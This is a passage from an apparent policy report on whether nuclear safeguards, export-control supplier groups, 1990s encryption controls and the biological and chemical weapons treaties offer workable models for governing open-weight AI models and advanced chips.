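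Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors while it ran a secret weapons programme, which the inspectors uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. They had been checking the material that Iraq declared, but much of the secret work took place elsewhere. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies and whistleblowers have helped to uncover such programmes. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and more information, but only in states that accept it. In 2003 inspectors correctly reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway and found no such programme.

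Inspectors found signs of a violation in North Korea, but no one stopped the country from building a bomb. In 1992, their samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It left the IAEA in 1994, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council did not punish the withdrawal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the regime, which can correct a breach only if states with other interests choose to act.

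The closest parallel to the problem of open weights is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia. Libya also received designs for a bomb. After the network collapsed in 2004, investigators found weapon designs on its members' computers, and nobody knows how many other copies exist. Yet Libya never came close to building a bomb, because it lacked the highly enriched uranium.

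Scholars disagree about how much of the world's nuclear restraint the treaty caused. States that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason to stay outside it, so a low rate of proliferation among members is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Many members also relied on American promises to defend them, and in the 1970s American pressure helped to end weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for states' self-selection into the treaty in a 2016 statistical study, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The cases above suggest that inspections mattered most to governments that were undecided or wanted to prove their restraint, and least to those determined to cheat.

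### Three proposals for AI

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), written by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI* reports that the statement exempted companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" but did not make clear which models this meant. A powerful open-weight model would presumably need the same approval as any other powerful model.

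*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, which appeared online in July 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and share the benefits of AI. It also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would play the role of the nonproliferation treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Because chips become outdated within a few years, a country that lost access would soon fall behind.

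Belfield proposes building the system gradually. Chip makers and large buyers would first record each chip transfer in a register. He thinks this could begin with reports from only six companies. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow. Inspections of data centres would come late, as they did in the nuclear regime, where states took thirteen years after the IAEA's founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. He thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China.

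The third proposal is aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres, cameras would show that the chips were still there, and officials would verify the destruction of obsolete ones. This part of the proposal relies on existing national agencies such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Hendrycks and his co-authors think China would cooperate out of self-interest, much as the United States and Russia worked together to secure Soviet nuclear material in the 1990s.

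*Superintelligence Strategy* treats weights as secret information. It says laboratories should protect them well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign spies, because that would take too much talent and time. It argues that publishing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because published weights are "irreversibly proliferated". It therefore proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

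The table shows how the parts of the nuclear regime correspond to the two detailed proposals, and what happens to each part when someone publishes a model's weights.

| Part | Nuclear regime | Belfield | Hendrycks and colleagues | Weights after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium and enriched uranium | The most advanced AI chips | Advanced AI chips and secret weights | A file that anyone can copy |
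| Facility | Reactors, enrichment plants, plutonium stores | The largest data centres | Data centres, with satellite searches for undeclared ones | Any machine with enough memory |
| Inspector | IAEA | International AI Agency | National export-control officers | No one able to find every copy |
| Benefit offered | Civil nuclear technology | Advanced chips and a share in AI's benefits | Easier licensing for reliable buyers | None, because users already have the model |
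| Penalty | Referral to the Security Council, loss of supplies | Loss of access to advanced chips | Fines, prosecution, loss of future shipments | Action against a known publisher or user, but no recall |

### Chips can be counted, published weights cannot

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. According to Belfield, each item of nuclear-related equipment on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, a single company dominates many steps in making advanced chips. Chips can also be counted exactly. If a data centre bought 20,000 and an inspector finds 19,400, then 600 are missing, whereas an apparent shortfall at a plutonium plant may be measurement error.

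Training a frontier model takes enough chips for such a system to notice. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. Tern's 6 × 10²⁵ operations would then take

6 × 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 19,000 chips for three months. Running the finished model takes far less. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold Tern. A register that could reliably catch the diversion of 19,000 chips might easily miss eight, and the criminals in Malaysia didn't divert any. They rented theirs.

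The material balance also fails for weights. When a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the store holds 8 kg less, but copying a model leaves the original file in place, so *M* is zero however many copies are stolen. Before publication, a developer can still guard the few machines that hold the weights and log who opens them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes logs of access and use as the counterpart of nuclear accounting, with audits of repositories in place of inspections. A model hub could keep such logs, and they would show that someone in São Paulo had downloaded Tern, but not what that person did with it or who received the next copy.

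Published weights therefore resemble Khan's bomb designs more than his centrifuges. The designs were of little use to Libya without highly enriched uranium. Someone who downloads a model also needs hardware, but only a small amount, and can rent it. Chip controls can still limit the scale of misuse, since a group running Tern on a thousand servers would need 8,000 chips.

A significant quantity of compute is also hard to define. The IAEA's figures for uranium have stayed the same since 1980 because the physics of a bomb has not changed, but the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with, by Epoch AI's rough estimates, a small fraction of the training compute. A fixed threshold would therefore soon miss models with the abilities it was meant to cover.

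Publishing model weights also gives countries less reason to accept inspections. In 1970, a country that wanted nuclear power needed foreign reactors and fuel, and had to accept inspections to get them. Today a country can download a capable AI model without promising anything in return. Belfield's agency could still offer the newest chips, which matter to countries that plan to train models or run them for millions of people. The offer would be less attractive to a government that needs a few thousand copies of an assistant for its civil servants.

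### The argument over the analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the whole comparison, partly because AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. The essay also argues that AI has no input that a group of states can keep from everyone else. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips don't meet this condition for long, because smugglers move them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

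The third ground is that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, while AI's strategic value grows gradually as it becomes more capable. An open-weight model slightly behind the best closed one may therefore be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. If so, controlling the few companies at the frontier would do little to limit the most important uses.

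One objection is that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that although a model is a file, training it requires huge, expensive facilities that inspectors can find and monitor. He thinks that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Critics also object that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on the dangers of nuclear weapons. Belfield answers that safety tests will supply the missing evidence. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, since most assessments credit it with success in setting standards and detecting violations.

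Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a policy that would not transfer still offers a lesson. Her review also covers work by Baker, who thinks states could verify an AI treaty about as well as some nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips and developed the necessary methods in advance. She therefore uses the analogy as a source of ideas and warnings, which is a weaker claim than saying that governments should copy nuclear institutions.

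The critics overstate their case on chips. Chinese developers are still short of chips, and their largest training runs remain much smaller than those of the leading American companies. The controls, though imperfect, have apparently slowed these developers down, but they may not work for long. China Telecom has already trained its open-weight Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, unwire.hk reported.

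The critics are mostly right about open weights. Belfield assumes that frontier training will become too expensive for start-ups and open-source groups, so regulators can focus on a few giant companies, but Kimi K3 came from a start-up. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by only months, so controlling frontier training would mostly delay the spread of frontier capabilities. An agency without China as a member would also have no inspectors in the country where companies train most of the leading open-weight models.

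The critics' third point is weaker. AI improves gradually overall, but a particular ability can still cross an important threshold, such as when a model becomes able to turn security fixes into working attacks. The virologist threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is of this kind. States would still have to agree on how to test whether a model has crossed such a threshold, which is harder than measuring a quantity of plutonium.

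AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. Standards of this kind would also be hard to enforce for published weights. Aviation standards have force partly because a country can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airline land, whereas people can download a model without any official approving it or knowing about it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, and instead adapts the IAEA model to oversee open-weight models. It also warns that AI moves faster than diplomacy and that companies could capture the regulator. Such a regime would have to specify what its inspectors certify, what prompts closer scrutiny, and how the response escalates after a violation. Specifying what to certify is fairly easy for a published model, since an inspector can download and test the same file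 as everyone else. The response to violations is the hardest part to specify, because even the strongest measures would leave copies in circulation.

### Proposals in 2026

Altman repeated the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said the world may need something like an IAEA, especially one that can respond rapidly to changing circumstances. The IAEA is a poor example of speed because its members took a long time to agree on inspections.

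Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also cited the IAEA as an example, but the plan he published in July follows the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that leading AI companies would fund the new body and independent technical experts would staff it. Companies would submit their models for up to 30 days of review before release. In a serious situation, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

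By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on an AI standards body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged countries at the United Nations to cooperate on safety standards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

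In October, Altman reportedly presented his staff with three possible outcomes of the AI race. In the first, an agency like the IAEA audits the most powerful systems before release and controls the world's use of computing power. In the second, the main laboratories merge into one organisation. In the third, which he called terrible, one company gains enough power to cut off its rivals' supply of chips. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* says that he favours the first. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) adds that OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support. Both articles rely on the news site The Information for their account of the private meeting, so they are not independent sources.

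Infobae reports that the industry body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is expected to start in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they believe it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Open-weight developers have particular reason to share this worry, since a body funded by their closed-model competitors could set tests that discourage publishing weights.

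A review before release would at least come at the right moment for an open-weight model, while one company still controls the weights. Thirty days would also give testers much more time than they had with Moonshot's Kimi K3. But Moonshot would have to agree to the review, because a private body set up by three American companies could not force it to take part.

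## Supplier groups and the attempt to control encryption software

Governments can coordinate export controls without a treaty or an inspectorate by forming a supplier group, an informal club of exporting states that apply a common control list through their national laws. The four groups operating today cover nuclear technology, chemical and biological technology, missiles, and conventional arms with related civilian goods. This approach is attractive for AI because only a few countries have companies that train strong open-weight models.

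### How a group works without a treaty

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, makes decisions by consensus and has no formal secretariat. Its members agree on lists of items and on conditions for selling them, then write both into national law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and the group does not vote on the application.

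Members also tell each other when they refuse an export license. If Germany and Italy belong to the same group, and Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a buyer it suspects of weapons work, Italy has to consult Germany before it approves a sale of the same tool to that buyer. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological items, calls its version of this rule "no undercut", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. The rule stops buyers from shopping around and reassures companies that competitors won't pick up the sales they lose. A "catch-all" rule extends licensing to unlisted items intended for a weapon.

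Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists a dual-use item (one with both civilian and weapons uses), its members consider whether proliferators have sought it, whether anyone can control it, whether controls would be feasible and useful, and how many suppliers there are. Published weights would fail the test of whether anyone can control them.

### Five groups and their outsiders

| Group | Period | Russia | China |
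|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Target | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | since 1975 | Founding member, as the Soviet Union | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | since 1985 | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | since 1987 | Member since 1995 | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | since 1996 | Founding member | Outside |

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military and advanced civilian technology from communist countries. A member could sell the most sensitive goods only if all the others agreed. The Soviet bloc's standard line of mainframe computers, which appeared in 1972, copied a design IBM had announced in 1964, though Soviet industry's own weaknesses explain part of the eight-year lag. Traders in neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden resold Western electronics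 until their governments tightened controls under American pressure. Companies in member countries also violated the controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

India's nuclear test of 1974 led the main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978, under American pressure, France withdrew from a contract to build a plutonium-separation plant in Pakistan. That slowed one of Pakistan's routes to a bomb but not Khan's centrifuge work. The group then did little until 1991. The IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005), which contains the group's own history, describes how Iraq bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed equipment. In 1992 the members added a dual-use list and the procedure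 for notifying refusals. They also agreed to supply nuclear items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

Membership has not always ensured compliance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and China later exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had accepted the required safeguards. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the country's controls as stringent.

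The Australia Group began after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies. According to the group, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 to coordinate their export licences, and members later extended the controls to biological agents. The controls made buying harder, but Iraq learned to make some ingredients itself, and Iran found suppliers in China. In 1997, the United States sanctioned several Chinese companies and individuals for such sales.

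The main rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime is that members should almost never export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The regime, together with American pressure, helped to end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing. But North Korea, which did not join, sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, and China supplied Pakistan. Sellers also design missiles to stay below the limits. Russia advertises an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Developers could likewise design models to stay below the two-trillion-weight threshold in China's draft.

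### What one veto can block

After the Cold War, Western governments wanted to bring Russia into the export control system. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how CoCom's 17 members agreed to keep their controls in place while they negotiated a successor, which governments agreed on in December 1995. That successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, so it is the most natural place for controls on AI. Its members report some sales to one another, but none can veto another's exports.

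However, any member can veto a change to the list. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia blocked several proposed additions, though all four groups still made small updates. In December 2025, Wassenaar's 42 members revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the EU acted on its own that year to add items Russia had blocked, including quantum technology and advanced computing chips.

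To get around the veto, EU member states formally accepted commitments to control the blocked items, and the European Commission then added those items to a separate "500 series" in the EU's own control list. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the EU extended the series in November 2026, mainly to data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment. Britain, Japan and Norway have supplemented Wassenaar in similar ways, but each list binds only the country or bloc that adopts it.

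The consensus rule also protects bad members. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling Russia, and Russia can block new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports one such case. China has likewise opposed India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016.

Even without a veto, the process is slow. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* estimates that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. By then any list of named models would be out of date, so a shared list would have to define a capability that national testers could check for.

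### Wassenaar's exemption for the public domain

Existing exemptions in the Wassenaar Arrangement would make a control-list entry for open weights ineffective. A general note in the Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology "in the public domain" and basic scientific research from controls, and a second note exempts public-domain software. "In the public domain" here means roughly what American export law counts as published, and copyright alone does not disqualify an item. An open-weight model with a permissive licence therefore qualifies, whether a government classes weights as technology or as software.

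Members copy the exemption into national law. Global Affairs Canada reproduces it almost word for word. To control open weights through Wassenaar, all 42 members would have to agree to amend these notes.

When Wassenaar tightened its encryption rules in 1998, the GNU Project, which develops free software, feared that the new text would cover its downloadable programs. After reading the text, it found that the public-domain exemption was still there and called the problem a false alarm, but noted that no lawyer had checked its interpretation.

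### How PGP left the United States

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s its users were mainly armies and spies, and the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, so a computer that tests a million a second will find the right one within 13 days. Testing all 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of a 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years, even at a trillion a second.

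In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Friends posted it to online bulletin boards, and copies soon turned up abroad. The next year volunteers released a much stronger version, with 128-bit keys, from Europe and New Zealand, so nobody had to export it from the United States. American customs officers began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

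The law also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing that code. PGP's supporters later took advantage of this by printing the program's source code in books, shipping them legally to Europe and scanning the pages.

Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that he would first have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He challenged the rules in court, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

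President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list that November. SAN credits the court ruling for the move, but software companies had also been lobbying for years to sell stronger products abroad. The relaxation was limited, because Commerce treated posting strong encryption code on the internet as an export unless the poster took precautions against foreign downloads, and it did not apply the exclusion for published material to such code. Clinton's order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what the software could do, regardless of any information it conveyed.

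An appeal panel sided with Bernstein in May 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000, before it could, Commerce relaxed its rules again. Anyone could now publish encryption source code online after emailing the agency the web address, and companies could sell products with keys of any length to most private customers after a technical review. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein, and no final appeal ruling settled the question. This record fits SAN's account, that the case ended years later on a technicality, better than Lawfare's, that it ended in a settlement that let Bernstein publish.

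### What the encryption case shows for weights

The encryption controls didn't stop people from getting a particular program if they wanted it, but they worked much better on companies with products to sell. For most of the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft shipped browsers with weaker encryption abroad, and many foreign users never replaced them, which delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by several years. Foreign competitors used that time to develop their own products, and by June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

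Chinese developers already hold the position that those foreign companies were still building, and American companies again oppose restrictions. Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* (2026) reports that more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against limits on open-weight models in summer 2026. On 4 August the government exempted open models, including foreign ones, from its new checks on frontier models.

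The comparison with encryption is weaker on the cost of development. One programmer could write PGP, and others could build similar programs from published mathematics. A frontier model takes months of training on thousands of advanced chips. Governments could therefore identify nearly everyone able to publish a strong model before it appeared, which was impossible for encryption software. The difference is smaller once a model has been released. PGP ran on a home computer, and although Tern needs a server with eight expensive chips, its users can rent one.

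Encryption and AI models also differ in the harm they can do. Encryption hides criminals' messages from the police, but it also protects banks, shops and hospitals from criminals. The case for relaxing the controls grew with online commerce. Weakened encryption even harmed the people it was meant to benefit. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using the old export-grade keys, which many systems still supported. A capable model also helps defenders, but it can carry out part of an attack itself. The argument that strong tools protect more people than they harm is therefore weaker for a model that turns security fixes into attacks before users have installed them.

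Delaying release is also more useful for model weights than it was for encryption software. Strong encryption from 1992 remained useful for decades, so holding it back for six months would have achieved little. If a government delayed a model's release by six months, software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before the release.

### Whether weights are speech

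An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would revive Bernstein's argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to weights, because people cannot read them to learn what their author thinks, as they can with source code.

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech, because weights are mainly functional, machine-readable parameters that people do not use to communicate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. *Bernstein* also does not establish that every program is protected to the same degree. In 2001 a federal appeal court accepted that a program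 for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order addressed what the program did.

A second essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The essay concedes that the point is contestable. The argument would be strongest against a law that banned models for their political answers, since such a law would plainly target ideas. A ban based on a model's ability to break into computers is closer to the DVD case.

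The functional view seems better for the weights themselves, but no court has decided the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights are speech. When the Supreme Court reviewed film censorship in the 1960s, it required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. A licensing scheme for weights could adopt the same rules. Commerce's letter to Anthropic would not have met them, because it took effect immediately, without a hearing.

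A Chinese company in Shanghai generally has no First Amendment rights for what it does abroad, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965 when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from overseas. If the government ordered the hub in Virginia to delete Tern, the hub and its American users could sue even though the developer could not.

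### A group of open-weight suppliers

Suppose China, the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates formed a supplier group for open weights. Before a company published a model, the company's government would test it for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. If testers found one, the government would refuse a licence to publish the model and would notify the other members. If Mistral later trained a model with the same ability, France would consult China before allowing its release.

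The ordinary no-undercut rule concerns a particular buyer, but a public release goes to everyone, so one undercutting member would defeat the control for every member. The notices would also contain sensitive material, because a rival that read about a model's dangerous capability would learn what is possible and how far the developer has come. Wassenaar has had this difficulty with Russia, which has tended to treat information exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

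China could apply such controls at home. Its draft catalogue would create licences for large models, though Akin notes that the catalogue falls under a different body of law from China's dual-use controls. The government would have to replace automatic licences for open releases with a real review, which is unlikely unless it comes to see the same abilities as a threat to China. Membership would also give Beijing a veto over changes to the list, and its nuclear exports to Pakistan show that it may interpret shared rules loosely. The United States would also have to reverse its August decision. Under these conditions, governments could agree to control a few tested abilities but not a broad list of powerful models.

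A supplier group without China could restrict only the weaker open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and recommends that American companies publish more models, after independent risk evaluations. If the group's members published fewer, users would have more reason to choose Chinese models. The group could ask model hubs and cloud companies in member countries to drop a dangerous Chinese model, but the Chinese hub ModelScope would still offer the file.

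Such a group would have more influence over chips, just as CoCom had more over computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) moves in this direction by restricting chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, though it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. If allied chip and equipment makers adopted matching rules, Chinese developers would find it harder to train Tern's successor, but the criminals in Malaysia could still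 run Tern on chips already there.

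## The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Supplier groups work mainly from lists of controlled items, whereas the biological and chemical weapons treaties rely on a general-purpose criterion, which bans items based on the holder's purpose. A vaccine maker may therefore keep a bacterium that a weapons programme may not.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 members and describes the treaty as the first multilateral one to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless the type and quantity are justified by medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out that the ban is therefore not absolute.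 A laboratory can keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify several tonnes.

The convention also bans equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Switzerland reserved the right to decide which equipment this covered, because hardly any equipment is used only for biological weapons. The United States objected that the ban covers items whose design indicates either that they could have no other use or that their makers intended this use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria. Crop sprayers and general language models would not meet them.

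No inspectorate checks compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements with lessons for AI, explains that the convention depends on members' commitments, national laws and exchanges of information. It is one of several works to single out the lack of formal verification. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

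The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The civilian cover worked because vaccine production and weapons production use similar equipment, and no foreign inspector had a right to enter and ask questions.

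In 1995 the BWC Ad Hoc Group began talks on adding inspections to the treaty. It negotiated from a "rolling text", printed with a warning that it implied no agreement on scope or content. By 2001 its chairman had turned this into a draft of about 200 pages, providing for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The concern about cheats was partly justified, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample and sterilise its equipment before anyone arrives. But rejecting the draft left the treaty with no inspections at all. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

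Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed verification again since 2022. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

### A purpose test with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, combines a similar criterion with inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The convention therefore allows police to use tear gas on rioters but prohibits armies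 from using it on enemy soldiers. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report that Russian forces were using tear gas on enemy soldiers.

Three lists, called schedules, tell companies what to declare and inspectors what to check.

| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful use | Main controls |
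|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Very little | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Limited, for example in inks | Declarations and inspections above low thresholds, no trade with non-members |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale, for example in plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 |

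The convention bans holding any chemical as a weapon, even one that is not listed in its schedules. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on any schedule, but using it still breached the convention. Members added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019. Chlorine has never been listed because every country needs it to treat water, but it counts as a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town.

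A new member has 30 days to make its declarations, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority, NACWC. Routine inspections then check declared factories against those declarations. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence risks exposing its sources or being wrong.

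Chemical companies helped make inspections possible. They opened plants for trial inspections, worked with negotiators on protecting trade secrets, and supported ratification, partly to distance themselves from weapons and partly because they stood to lose trade if their country stayed out of the treaty. Drug and biotechnology companies were much more hostile to the 2001 draft protocol on biological weapons. An AI inspectorate would need some of the same goodwill from developers. Open-weight developers have less to hide than closed ones, since anyone can already examine their finished models, but most still keep their training data secret.

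Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed every stockpile they declared. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants and watched the work on closed-circuit television (OPCW). Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, which was American, on 7 July 2023, bringing the total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023).

Syria made a false declaration of its chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the treaty in 2013 to ward off airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to AP (2026). Government forces continued to use sarin and chlorine. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that OPCW investigators had identified the perpetrators of seven chemical attacks in Syria by January 2026. It attributes such attacks to government forces and to Islamic State.

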